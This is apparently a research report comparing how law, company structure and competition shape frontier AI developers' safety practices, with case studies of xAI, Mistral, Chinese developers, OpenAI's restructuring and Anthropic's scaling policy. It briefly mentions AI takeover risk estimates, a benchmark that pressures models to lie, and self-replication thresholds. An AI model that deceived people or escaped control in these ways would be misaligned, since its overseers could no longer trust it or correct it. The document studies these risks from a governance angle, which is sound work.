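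Location could affect a company's safety practices through its investors, the people it can hire or the laws it has to obey. Laws are the easiest of these to check because their duties and dates are written down.

### The laws and their dates

METR (2026) summarises four laws that set safety duties for frontier developers in Europe and the United States.

| Law | When duties begin | Status on June 3, 2026, when the index stopped collecting evidence | Where a company's safety framework goes |
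|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | August 2, 2025 | In force, but the EU could not enforce it until August 2, 2026 | To the EU's AI Office, with a public summary only where necessary |
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | In force | On the company's website |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | Not yet in force | On the company's website |
| Illinois' SB 315 | January 1, 2027, but 2028 for frameworks and audits | Not yet in force | On the company's website |

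These laws apply regardless of where a company has its headquarters. The EU's rules generally cover models that took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train, if the developer offers them in the EU, so Anthropic has to obey them just as Mistral does. The state laws start at 10²⁶ operations, and most of their duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. Regulatory exposure, meaning the laws and official pressure a developer faces, therefore depends on size and sales as well as on home country.

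### xAI's fall from fourth to seventh

xAI faces the same American laws as Anthropic and OpenAI, and its grade fell while those laws got stricter. SB 53 took effect between the December 2025 and July 2026 editions of the index. Over the same period xAI went from a D, which means at least 1.0 points, to 0.65.

xAI's safety testing was thin. Its November 2025 report on Grok 4.1 covered biology, chemistry and hacking but had no data on whether the model could do AI research by itself. One reviewer said the testing had "gaping holes".

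xAI does set numerical limits, which few developers do, but they aren't demanding. Under the framework that xAI (2025) published on December 30, a model may answer fewer than 1 in 20 of a set of forbidden questions about biology and chemistry. It must also lie less than half the time on MASK, a test that puts models under pressure to be dishonest. A model that lied 49% of the time would pass. Reviewers found nothing in xAI's framework that connected a failed test to a decision about release, which in their view made the limits "effectively non-binding".

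The reviewers graded an older version of the framework, from August 2025. The newer version probably wouldn't have changed xAI's rank. Raising the company's frameworks grade from a D to Meta's C- would have added about 0.12 points to its overall score, still leaving it behind Alibaba Cloud.

xAI also lost Jimmy Ba, a co-founder who led research and safety, in February 2026, according to Fortune's *Half of xAI founding team has left Elon Musk's AI company* (2026). Musk's other remaining co-founders had left by the end of March. The Future of Life Institute found no evidence of a meaningful safety team. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* quotes a former employee who told The Verge, "There is zero safety whatsoever in the company," and said Musk regarded safety measures as censorship. Musk attributed some of the departures to a restructuring to "improve speed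 of execution". The former employee is anonymous and may have a grudge, but the departure of the person in charge of safety is documented.

Devin Kim, a former xAI engineer, makes similar claims in a lawsuit. He says he repeatedly warned the company about safety and discriminatory bias in Grok, according to Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings*. Kim left in September 2025, according to 凤凰网科技's *SpaceX上市前被起诉* (2026), more than three months before SB 53's whistleblower protections began. He now heads an AI safety think tank, Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports. These are allegations, and Kim filed them in June 2026, just too late to affect the grades.

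xAI also disclosed less than before, since it stopped answering the institute's survey. It has published some of the instructions it gives its models, but no general description of how they should behave, which both Anthropic and OpenAI provide.

SpaceX's purchase of xAI in February 2026 is another possible cause. *SpaceX and xAI* (Wayt, 2026) reports that the merged company had reorganised xAI's senior leadership by May. But some of the trouble began before the merger. Grok 4's safety report was already missing in July 2025, and five of the first six co-founders to leave did so in the year before February 2026.

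Part of the fall in xAI's score may come from changes to the index. The July edition added two indicators to the current harms domain, one for major incidents and one for military work, and xAI failed that domain. Reviewers cited reports that Grok had produced sexual images of children on a large scale. If reviewers weighted all indicators equally, failing both new ones could have lowered xAI's overall score by at most 0.16 points, and not answering the survey by at most another 0.07. The total fall was at least 0.35 points, so at least 0.12 points would have some other cause.

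SB 53 would not have prevented the harm that reviewers criticised most. A company can comply fully and still release an image generator that people use to abuse children, because the law covers catastrophes. It defines these as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from causes such as weapons, autonomous cyberattacks and loss of control.

xAI may have improved since then. In September 2026 its new owner released Grok 4.7 with "safety upgrades", according to the headline of Deutscher (2026), in *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

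### Mistral and the European Code of Practice

Mistral came last even though it is based in the EU, which has the most developed AI law of the three regions. The EU also has a voluntary Code of Practice that explains how to comply with the AI Act, with chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Mistral signed all three chapters, as did Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025).

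xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. TechInformed reports that it accused the rest of the Code of "overreach", that Meta refused to sign any of it, and that no Chinese company was on the list. Companies that don't sign still have to obey the AI Act, but they must show in some other way that they comply.

When reviewers graded Mistral, its duties under the Act had been in force for ten months, but the EU could not yet punish anyone for ignoring them. Mistral's last place is therefore weak evidence about what the law can do once regulators enforce it.

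Mistral may also have sent the AI Office a safety framework that reviewers couldn't see. The Code requires companies with the most advanced models to write a framework and share it with the office, but they need to publish a summary only where it helps to manage the risk. The chapter may not even cover Mistral's models, since the AI Office can exempt a model above the threshold. California's SB 53, by contrast, requires large developers to put their frameworks online, so graders who rely on public documents will notice its effects much sooner than those of Europe's law.

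Undisclosed safety work can't fully explain Mistral's result, though. Its models did badly on safety benchmarks, which outsiders can run without the company's help. Reviewers also found that its leaders consistently play down the risks of frontier AI. Mistral still hasn't published the safety framework it promised at the Seoul summit.

European regulation applies to Anthropic as well as Mistral, since both sell in the EU, and both signed the whole Code. Mistral's legal duties to the EU are no heavier than Anthropic's, though being European may bring other disadvantages, such as less money for research.

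### What Chinese law requires

DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai have to obey several binding national laws that cover cybersecurity, data and personal information, along with rules on generative AI that date from 2023. The Future of Life Institute lists what these rules require of companies:

- They file details of their algorithms with the government.
- They carry out a security assessment before release.
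- They label AI-generated content.
- They keep records of where their training data came from.
- They make their models refuse certain kinds of request.

Regulators can fine a company that breaks the rules up to 50 million yuan or 5% of its turnover, suspend its service or remove its app from stores, and some offences can lead to prison. Detailed technical standards are officially voluntary, but companies follow them because regulators use them to decide whether a company has met its binding duties.

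Very little of this concerns catastrophic risk. China has no binding national rule that explicitly covers the risks of frontier AI. A government policy framework recommends attention to weapons and loss of control, but it is unenforceable. A draft standard from Shanghai lists biological weapons, deception and self-replication as dangerous abilities but requires tests only for help with cyberattacks. Shenzhen requires companies to assess high-risk AI in advance, but its rule doesn't apply to these three developers, which are based in Beijing and Zhejiang.

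If Chinese law shapes what the three Chinese developers do, they should score best on the everyday harms it covers and worst on catastrophic risk. The grades mostly fit this pattern. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C- for current harms, a full point above Meta's D-, and all three Chinese developers got an F for both risk assessment and existential safety. DeepSeek fits less well because it got only a D- for current harms, despite facing the same national rules as the other two.

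The institute says of all three companies, in identical words, that "its rating largely reflects the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This may explain what they have in common, but it can't explain why Z.ai's score is nearly twice DeepSeek's. It is also hard to test without a Chinese developer that doesn't face these rules.

Reviewers also criticized how much the companies leave to the state. They called deferring entirely to government guidance "complete passivity" for a developer of highly advanced AI. They would presumably make the same criticism of an American company that did only what the law required.

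### Safety work that reviewers can't see

Chinese developers report to regulators, while American developers tend to publish voluntary commitments, so an index built on public documents favors the American developers. In the evidence on dangerous abilities that reviewers received, most entries for DeepSeek and Alibaba were "Not Mentioned". A company would get that entry whether it had run no tests or had given its results only to a regulator.

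The institute tried to correct for this by giving reviewers a summary of the relevant Chinese rules for each domain and including Yi Zeng, who works in Beijing, on the panel. It also warned that a lack of voluntary promises may partly reflect what Chinese regulators expect. But reviewers still had to decide how much credit to give for an assessment they couldn't read.

Z.ai answered the survey and Alibaba didn't, so comparing their scores partly tests whether Chinese developers do a lot of good safety work in private. If they do, describing some of it should have clearly raised Z.ai's score. Reviewers credited Z.ai with useful incident response plans, but it scored only 0.01 points higher than Alibaba. This is weak evidence that there is little hidden work, because the two companies may differ in other ways.

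Counting hidden work could raise a developer's score considerably. If Z.ai had private tests as good as OpenAI's, and reviewers raised its F for risk assessment to a C+, its overall score would rise by up to 0.38 points to 1.26, still just behind Meta. If it also had a private safety framework as good as OpenAI's, it could reach 1.53 and take fourth place, but Google DeepMind would still be almost half a point ahead.

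### Safety frameworks before and after the deadlines

Publication dates are another test of whether law explains good practice. If a company published a safety framework years before any law required one, law can't be the only cause. If several companies published just before a deadline, that would suggest it is. The table counts from August 2, 2025, when the EU's duties became the first to apply.

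| Developer | First published framework | Time before or after the first legal duty | Latest version by June 3, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | September 2023 | 22 months before | April 29, 2026 |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | 19 months before | April 15, 2025 |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | 14 months before | April 17, 2026 |
| Meta | February 2025 | 6 months before | April 7, 2026 |
| xAI | August 2025, after a draft in February | 18 days after | December 30, 2025 |
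| Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Z.ai | None | | |

Four of the five companies published before they had to. The largest group published in February 2025, when a voluntary deadline fell. Sixteen companies had agreed at the Seoul summit in May 2024 to publish frameworks, as METR notes, and these were due at the next summit, in Paris that February. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon all published that month, and xAI released its draft. A public promise with a deadline seems to have led companies without a safety mission to publish.

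The five American developers also published their frameworks in the same order as they rank in the 2026 index. A random order would match 1 time in 120. The five would rank in the same order even without the index's grades for frameworks. Since all five expected much the same laws, law can't easily explain the order. A safety mission could explain why Anthropic was first, but so could its being one of the most advanced developers. The first three companies to publish also had the models closest to having dangerous abilities, and one of the three, Google DeepMind, had no stated safety mission.

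xAI is the company whose dates fit the legal explanation best. On July 31, 2025 it said it would sign the Code's safety chapter, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025). The EU's duties began two days later, and xAI published its final framework that month. It issued a new version two days before SB 53 took effect, and another on June 30, 2026, about a month before the EU could start enforcing the AI Act.

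The wording follows the laws too. The December version declares that it complies with SB 53 and quotes the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The version from xAI (2026) adds harmful manipulation as a main risk area, so its list now matches the four risks in the Code. Its list of test methods is almost word for word the same as the Code's.

xAI still opposed some regulation. One day before the date on its December framework, it sued to block another California law, which requires companies to reveal what data they train on. Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025) quotes its complaint about a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime".

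Not every rewrite made the framework stricter. In the June version, xAI promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, but the section on acceptable risks no longer gives limits on how often a model may answer forbidden questions (1 in 20) or lie (1 in 2). SB 53 may have encouraged this, because a large developer that breaks its own framework can now be fined up to $1 million per violation, which makes a precise number a legal risk. However, xAI kept both numbers in the version it wrote for SB 53, so fear of fines can't be the whole explanation.

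Law has affected even Anthropic, the developer with the clearest safety mission. Besides the scaling policy it has published since 2023, Anthropic now has a compliance framework that defines large-scale harm using the same figures as SB 53. In the scaling policy, "catastrophic" refers only to more extreme events, such as threats to humanity's existence. The compliance framework also covers hacking and harmful manipulation, which the current scaling policy leaves out of its main risk categories.

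### Acting before a law arrives

Companies can respond to a law before it passes. A developer that expects regulation may publish a framework early to get used to the work, or to persuade legislators that more regulation is unnecessary. Chinese companies similarly adjust to draft rules before anyone can enforce them.

California's debate allows a rough check of this. A much stricter bill, SB 1047, appeared in February 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. Newsom then convened a group of experts, who published their report in June 2025. SB 53 follows the report's recommendations and is "much narrower than its predecessor", according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, which gave companies three months to prepare, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier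 Model Disclosure Law* (2025) reported. The law firm ZwillGen advised developers that their existing safety policies might need an overhaul.

Anthropic and OpenAI published before SB 1047 was introduced, so they weren't reacting to it. Google DeepMind published while the bill was pending, as we would expect if fear of a California law had been the main motive for the other companies. But Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published five months after the veto, when a strict state law looked less likely and that motive should have weakened.

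This doesn't entirely rule out anticipation of regulation. The EU had already adopted its AI Act by then, and the duties for frontier models were due to take effect that August. Even in September 2023, European legislators were negotiating the Act and the White House had just collected its voluntary promises. Every frontier developer could guess that rules were coming, but that guess led Anthropic to publish 17 months before Meta.

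SB 53 built on earlier company frameworks, so some of what xAI published in December 2025 may be an indirect effect of Anthropic's mission.

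## OpenAI from 2015 to 2026: one founding, several structures

Comparing a company with itself over time, as with Meta's changes of release strategy, holds its founding and home country constant. Of the nine developers, OpenAI suits this comparison best. Since 2015 it has had three legal structures, grown from a research nonprofit into one of the world's most valuable companies, and reworded its mission several times.

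To see what such a comparison can show, suppose a company's safety practice is the sum of a few influences:

practice in a given year = founding + structure + money + competition

OpenAI's founding is the same in 2019 and 2026, so any difference in its practice between those years reflects the combined effect of whatever changed. Comparing the two years is helpful for studying structure, but because the mission was there throughout, we can't use OpenAI's later history to measure how much it was worth to begin with.

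A decline in OpenAI's safety practice would show at most that a founding mission doesn't sustain itself. The mission might still have made the company safer than it would otherwise have been. For example, if OpenAI's safety score fell from 3 points to 2, but would have fallen from 2.5 to 1 without the mission, the mission's benefit would have grown from half a point to a full point.

### From a nonprofit to a public benefit corporation

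Much of the inside evidence about OpenAI comes from Musk's lawsuit, which accused the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of abandoning a charitable mission to enrich insiders. The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026. The exhibits listed by The Verge (2026) include a June 2015 email in which Altman proposed the laboratory to Musk and wrote that safety should be a first-class requirement. This is somewhat stronger than the public announcement that December, though a private email doesn't count as a stated purpose.

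OpenAI began as a nonprofit with no owners. In 2019 it added a for-profit subsidiary to raise money for computing power, and capped how much investors could earn. Profits above the cap would go to the nonprofit, whose board still controlled the whole organization. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the cap was not transparent.

Natasha McCauley, who joined the nonprofit's board in November 2018, testified that she had been "cautiously optimistic" about this arrangement because it was "structured to resist pressure from investors". She said it depended on management keeping the board informed. In her account of what went wrong, reported by The Mendocino Voice (2026), Altman resisted oversight, senior leaders raised concerns about him, and the board doubted it could trust what he told it.

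In November 2023 the board fired Altman. Most employees threatened to leave, and within days he was back and McCauley had resigned. The directors had full legal authority to dismiss him, but they couldn't enforce the decision once staff and investors sided with him. It's harder to say what the episode shows about safety, because the board said publicly that Altman hadn't been candid with it but cited no particular danger.

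The need for funding then pushed OpenAI towards a third structure. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that in late 2024 OpenAI raised $6.6 billion that would turn into debt unless it became a more conventional for-profit company. That December OpenAI proposed to turn its subsidiary into a public benefit corporation and free it from the nonprofit's control. The nonprofit would have received shares and spent the proceeds on charity. Not For Private Gain, a campaign against the plan, points out that the charitable work had no explicit connection to AI safety.

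OpenAI dropped the most controversial part in May 2025, after pressure from former employees and from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The restructuring went ahead in October 2025 with the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, still in control. The two states attached conditions, which appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and in an agreement between OpenAI and the California Attorney General (2025):

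- Only the foundation appoints the company's directors, and it can also remove them.
- On safety and security questions, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not shareholders' financial interests.
- A safety committee of the foundation's board can demand extra safeguards or stop a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
- The committee's chair may attend the company's board meetings but may not be one of its directors.
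- The foundation gives California at least 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change in the company's mission or control.
- The company reports publicly each year on its progress towards the mission.

The nonprofit foundation now owns about 26% of the company, but a special class of shares lets it choose the whole board, however small its financial stake. Gioino writes that the foundation "ceded" almost three-quarters of its control, but that figure is the share of the company it doesn't own. The foundation can give up the special shares only if its own board decides to.

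A more serious weakness is that the foundation and the company can share most of their directors. Delaware requires only two foundation directors who don't also serve on the company's board, and gave OpenAI a year to comply. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control "is illusory" because it had never imposed its values on the business. The firing of Altman seems to be only weak evidence against Weissman's claim, because it was reversed within a week.

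The attorneys general could bargain with OpenAI only because its founders had made it a charity rather than an ordinary business. California supervises charitable assets held in the state, and under Delaware law the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, here "all of humanity". OpenAI's mission was not enough on its own in 2024, but the legal form that came with it gave outsiders a way to protect it, an effect the subtraction above would miss.

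### The mission in OpenAI's tax filings

An American nonprofit describes its mission every year in a tax return. The wording that Willison collected changed as follows:

| Tax year | What OpenAI said about safety | What it said about money |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2020 | It wants to "help the world build safe AI technology" | "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
| 2021 | It will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself | The same |
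| 2022 and 2023 | As in 2021, and its AI "safely benefits humanity" | The same |
| 2024 | Nothing | Nothing |

OpenAI's filing for 2024 became public in November 2025, just after the restructuring. It reduced the mission to one sentence, about ensuring that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The new wording dropped "safely", which was added only in 2022, although Gioino says that every earlier filing had contained it. Deleting "safe AI technology", which had been in the mission in some form from the start, was the bigger change.

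The new sentence is nearly the same as one in OpenAI's 2018 charter, where several promises about safety followed it. Gioino quotes OpenAI's explanation that "the words and approach changed to serve the same goal". Alnoor Ebrahim, a professor at Tufts University who noticed the deletion, replies that it will be hard to hold the boards accountable for safety if neither board's mission mentions it.

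The conditions set by the attorneys general partly answer Ebrahim, since they give the safety committee explicit powers. But they also make the removal of "safely" from the mission matter more, because directors facing a safety question must now consider only the mission, which is to benefit humanity. A director could argue in good faith that releasing a risky medical model early would benefit humanity more than waiting. That argument would be harder to make if the mission still said "safely". The charter, which OpenAI agreed to keep publishing, gives some guidance.

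The filing's wording is a poor indicator of OpenAI's practice. OpenAI strengthened its language about safety in 2021 and 2022, as it was becoming a product company. It then deleted that language around the time it accepted its most detailed legal duties on safety.

### Safety teams and the promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and Leike to work out how to control AI much more capable than people. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to then, to be used over four years. This amount was fixed, so if OpenAI's total computing power grew tenfold, the team's share would fall to 2%.

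The team lasted less than a year. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that the team had been "struggling" for computing resources, according to TechCentral. OpenAI dissolved the team and said that another co-founder, John Schulman, would oversee the work. Schulman left for Anthropic that August. Leike's complaint suggests that OpenAI fell short of its promise, but it doesn't show by how much.

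Another team, AGI Readiness, worked on the risks of artificial general intelligence and how to reduce them. OpenAI closed it in late 2024. Rosie Campbell, a member of the team, testified that staff could look for other jobs in the company but that she saw no opening for the work she wanted to do. She thought OpenAI would struggle to fulfil its mission if nobody did such work. Sutskever testified that the superalignment team had been doing OpenAI's most important work "for the long term", according to *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman's OpenAI Ouster*.

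According to Tech Brew, an April 2026 New Yorker investigation found that OpenAI had closed most of its safety teams. The investigation drew on memos by Sutskever and more than 200 pages of notes that Dario Amodei took while working at OpenAI. Both men now run competitors, so there is reason to be cautious about their interpretations, though they wrote the documents at the time.

Closing a team doesn't necessarily end its work, because researchers can continue it elsewhere in the company. The number of technical safety papers is a rough check on whether they do. The Future of Life Institute counts papers relevant to extreme risks, building on a list by Zach Stein-Perlman that ran to July 2025.

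| Safety papers published | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 7 | 13 |
| 2024 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 2025 | 9 | 20 | 9 |
| January to May 2026 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

OpenAI published three fewer safety papers in the year after it closed the two teams. That drop is unremarkable next to Google DeepMind's, which published two fewer without any comparable upheaval, but large next to Anthropic, whose output nearly doubled. Papers also come out months after the research, so some of OpenAI's 2024 papers may be by people who had already left. Still, OpenAI kept publishing at a modest rate, so the count doesn't support a claim that its safety research collapsed.

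OpenAI strengthened board oversight of safety while it was losing safety staff. It set up a new safety committee in May 2024, the same month Sutskever and Leike left. In September it made this an independent board committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University (OpenAI, *An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Altman, who had been a member, left the committee. The attorneys general later wrote the committee's powers into their conditions.

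### Testing before release

Nobody has published a consistent record of how long OpenAI tests each model. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, about seven months after it finished training the model in August 2022. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that some testers had only days to test newer models. A company gets faster with practice and can automate much of the work, so shorter tests aren't always worse, but newer models also have more dangerous abilities to test for.

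Two specific lapses also came up at the trial. Campbell described how Microsoft made GPT-4 available in India through Bing before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated the model, according to NeuronFeed. Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week* reports that Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, testified that Altman had claimed a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, didn't need the safety board's review. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's lawyers hired as an expert, said a nonprofit's board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe.

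These lapses involved two models from 2023 or earlier, when a nonprofit board with a majority of outside directors controlled OpenAI and investors' returns were capped. The 2025 restructuring can't have caused them, and anyone who thinks the old structure kept OpenAI careful has to explain why it didn't prevent them. Commercial pressure is a plausible explanation, since Microsoft was both OpenAI's biggest investor and the company that released GPT-4 early.

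Court evidence has its own biases. Musk's lawyers chose these witnesses, and Musk owns a competitor, xAI. Schizer, who charged $1,500 an hour, gave opinions that assumed Musk's lawyers would prove their version of events. No court has decided whether they did. *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* (Goldman, 2026) reports that on May 18 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, without ruling on the substance. But the witnesses testified under oath and faced questions from OpenAI's lawyers, and some of their answers helped OpenAI. Campbell said she thought OpenAI was safer than xAI.

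OpenAI rewrote its safety framework in April 2025, six months before the restructuring. Besides adding the clause about competitors, it stopped treating persuasion and mass manipulation as dangers to test for before release, and said it would handle them through its terms of service instead. Oren Etzioni, former chief executive of the Allen Institute for AI, told Fortune (2025) that this was a mistake "given the increasing persuasive power of LLMs". A safety researcher at another organisation found the change reasonable, because manipulation is hard to measure before people use a model.

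OpenAI's public reporting on its tests has meanwhile improved relative to other companies' reporting. By July 2026, reviewers for the Future of Life Institute ranked it first for risk assessment. OpenAI was also the only developer to disclose when outside testing took place relative to internal use, though it disclosed that outside testers had finished only "after some period of broad internal use".

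### Index grades before and after the restructuring

OpenAI's overall grade fell from C+ in December 2025 to C in July 2026, but the underlying scores barely changed, so the lower grade is little evidence of a decline after the restructuring. The first edition in the table is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024).

| Edition | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
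| December 2024 | 1.32 | 2.13 | 1.55 |
| July 2025 | 2.10 | 2.64 | 1.76 |
| December 2025 | 2.31 | 2.67 | 2.08 |
| July 2026 | 2.28 | 2.66 | 2.01 |

OpenAI lost 0.03 points, which took it below the 2.3 boundary for a C+. Changes to the index could account for the whole loss. The July 2026 edition added its two new indicators to the current harms domain, where OpenAI previously had a C-. With equal weights, an F on both would have lowered OpenAI's overall score by 0.06 points, and an A+ on both would have raised it by 0.10. OpenAI's grade for current harms rose to a C, so its losses came from other domains. The largest drop, from B to C+ in risk assessment, was the same as Anthropic's.

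A method called difference-in-differences tries to remove changes that affect everyone, such as a stricter panel or a new law. It compares how much one company changed with how much another did:

estimated effect = (OpenAI after − OpenAI before) − (other company after − other company before)

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025) used evidence up to November 8, eleven days after the restructuring, and its reviewers were already commenting on the new structure. The last edition clearly from before the restructuring is therefore the institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025). From July 2025 to July 2026, OpenAI's score rose by 0.18 points, Anthropic's by 0.02 and Google DeepMind's by 0.25.

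The estimated effect of the restructuring is +0.16 points if we compare OpenAI with Anthropic, and −0.07 if we compare it with Google DeepMind. Because the estimates have opposite signs, they don't show whether OpenAI got better or worse. Google DeepMind answered the institute's survey for the first time in December 2025, and reviewers credited it for doing so. That may explain part of its gain, which would make OpenAI look worse by comparison.

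A new legal structure should show most clearly in the governance domain. OpenAI's grade there rose by 0.3 points over the year, from C- to C, while Google DeepMind's rose by 0.7, from D to C-, and Anthropic's fell by 0.7, from A- to B. The estimate for OpenAI is therefore +1.0 compared with Anthropic and −0.4 compared with Google DeepMind. Anthropic's grade fell even though the institute described its legal structure the same way both times. One possible reason is that the institute had moved lobbying from governance to information sharing. Anthropic had been more supportive of AI safety laws than most American developers, and this probably helped its governance grade until the move.

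Difference-in-differences works only if the companies would have changed by the same amount without the restructuring. Earlier changes can help check this. Between December 2024 and July 2025, OpenAI gained 0.78 points, Anthropic 0.51 and Google DeepMind 0.21, so OpenAI was already catching up with Anthropic and pulling away from Google DeepMind before it restructured. A critic could therefore argue that the restructuring slowed OpenAI's progress, even though the comparison with Anthropic gives a positive estimate. The early scores are weak evidence for that argument too, because the institute substantially revised its indicators after the first edition.

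The companies also affect each other. Leike and Schulman went from OpenAI to Anthropic in 2024. If losing them lowered OpenAI's score by 0.1 and gaining them raised Anthropic's by 0.1, the estimated effect would be −0.2, twice the real loss at OpenAI. OpenAI has also hired from Anthropic, including its current head of preparedness, who oversees work on catastrophic risks.

Over the index's four editions OpenAI has gained 0.96 points, far more than Anthropic's 0.53 or Google DeepMind's 0.46. This is evidence against a steady decline in its safety practice. But the index began only in December 2024, after the board crisis, the breakup of teams and most of the famous departures, so it has no scores for OpenAI in 2019 or 2022. OpenAI could have recovered from a low point, or become better at publishing the documents that raise its score. In July 2025 the institute was still advising it to "rebuild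 lost safety team capacity".

Even with better scores, the causes would be hard to separate because they occurred together. In about a year, from late 2024 to late 2025, OpenAI raised money on condition that it restructure, closed its readiness team, loosened its safety framework, shortened its stated mission and changed its legal form. Competition grew throughout, as Google, Anthropic and DeepSeek released models that could take its customers. With the same investors and rivals, OpenAI might have made most of the same decisions under its old structure, which was in place when it closed the superalignment team. Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened their pause commitments without changing their legal form.

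### OpenAI's case for its structure

Altman told the court that a for-profit structure was the only way to raise enough money to build safe and powerful AI, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The argument follows from the charter, which holds that OpenAI has to be at the frontier to influence how AI develops. If that's right, an underfunded nonprofit with perfect governance would have failed at its mission, because other companies would have built the technology without it.

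The restructuring also made the nonprofit very rich. By the trial, its stake was worth an estimated $200 billion, and it had announced plans to spend $25 billion on curing diseases and on "AI resilience". The OpenAI Foundation describes the latter as practical ways to maximise AI's benefits and minimise its risks. Randall Jackson, a lawyer for OpenAI, asked Schizer whether a lack of money kept OpenAI from pursuing any part of its mission. Schizer replied that the nonprofit could have had even more if its board had done its job. In his view, it gave up value to Microsoft and others without checking what it got in return.

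Campbell objected on more basic grounds, agreeing that commercial products need enormous computing power but saying it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission". Whether she is right depends on how one reads the mission. The charter allows for building general AI first, which is very expensive, but also for making sure that general AI benefits everyone, whoever builds it, which might not be as expensive.

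When a safe choice would cost the company revenue, OpenAI relies on the foundation's safety committee and a formal promise to put safety decisions before financial ones. Fortune (2025) describes that promise as the heart of the agreements with the states. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who once worked at OpenAI, joined the committee in September 2026 and is difficult to dismiss as a figurehead. He wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026) that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He added that his joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's practices, and that outsiders should judge developers by behaviour they can verify.

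Two months later, Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover in the next year at about 10%. He said of AI laboratories' work on better algorithms, "I think they should stop that right now" (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*). OpenAI probably wasn't looking for a quiet committee when it chose him.

By Christiano's own standard, though, an appointment matters less than what the committee does. Better evidence would be a case where the committee stopped a release that OpenAI's thresholds allowed. Such a decision would now be expensive because, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*, OpenAI is preparing to go public at a valuation of nearly $1 trillion.

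## Anthropic's scaling policy from 2023 to 2026: a mission under competition

In September 2023, Anthropic published the Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework from any AI developer. In it, Anthropic committed to stop training and releasing more capable models if its safeguards weren't ready for them. Anthropic withdrew this pause commitment in February 2026 but still delayed a model nine months later.

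A promise to stop is easy to keep until a company gets close to having to act on it, so the policy is a harder test of Anthropic's mission than most of what the scorecards measure. The main rival explanation for what happened is race position, meaning how far a developer is ahead of or behind its competitors in capability. A company with rivals close behind may loosen its rules whatever its founders wanted, while a company far ahead can more easily be strict.

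### Versions 1.0 to 2.2

Version 1.0 of the policy was a set of if-then rules. If a model became able to help someone make a biological weapon, for example, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards against misuse and theft. Anthropic called these sets AI Safety Levels. It described levels 2 and 3 in detail but left level 4 and above mostly undefined, since it didn't yet know what such models would be like. The policy also required Anthropic to test its models every three months, using tests designed to give warning while a model was still a sixfold scale-up away from a dangerous ability.

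After a year, Anthropic admitted to four lapses. One round of tests was three days late. Some tests left out standard techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area weren't designed to provide the sixfold margin. Anthropic had also replaced some tasks specified in the policy without updating it.

None of this was serious, but version 2.0 dealt with two of the lapses by relaxing the rules. Anthropic now had six months between rounds of tests and could make rough estimates instead of showing a sixfold margin. It said that rushed tests are worse and that nobody could calculate the margin reliably. Both reasons are plausible, though a company that found the rules inconvenient could have given them too.

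| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 19, 2023 | Ties safeguards to dangerous abilities, with a pause if they aren't ready |
| 2.0 | October 15, 2024 | Doubles the time between tests; adds a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research; an ability to survive and copy itself no longer triggers stricter safeguards automatically |
| 2.1 | March 31, 2025 | Splits the research threshold in two; drops a promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below |
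| 2.2 | May 14, 2025 | Leaves more kinds of malicious insider out of the level 3 security standard |
| 3.0 | February 24, 2026 | Drops the pause commitment; adds risk reports and a roadmap of safety goals |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April 2 to July 8, 2026 | Redefine the research threshold twice; let Anthropic's trust demand outside reviews; allow fewer staff to see complete risk reports |

The policy did make Anthropic adopt some expensive safeguards. In May 2025 it applied level 3 safeguards for the first time, including AI systems that screen users' requests and Claude's answers for help with chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic says the policy pushed it to develop them.

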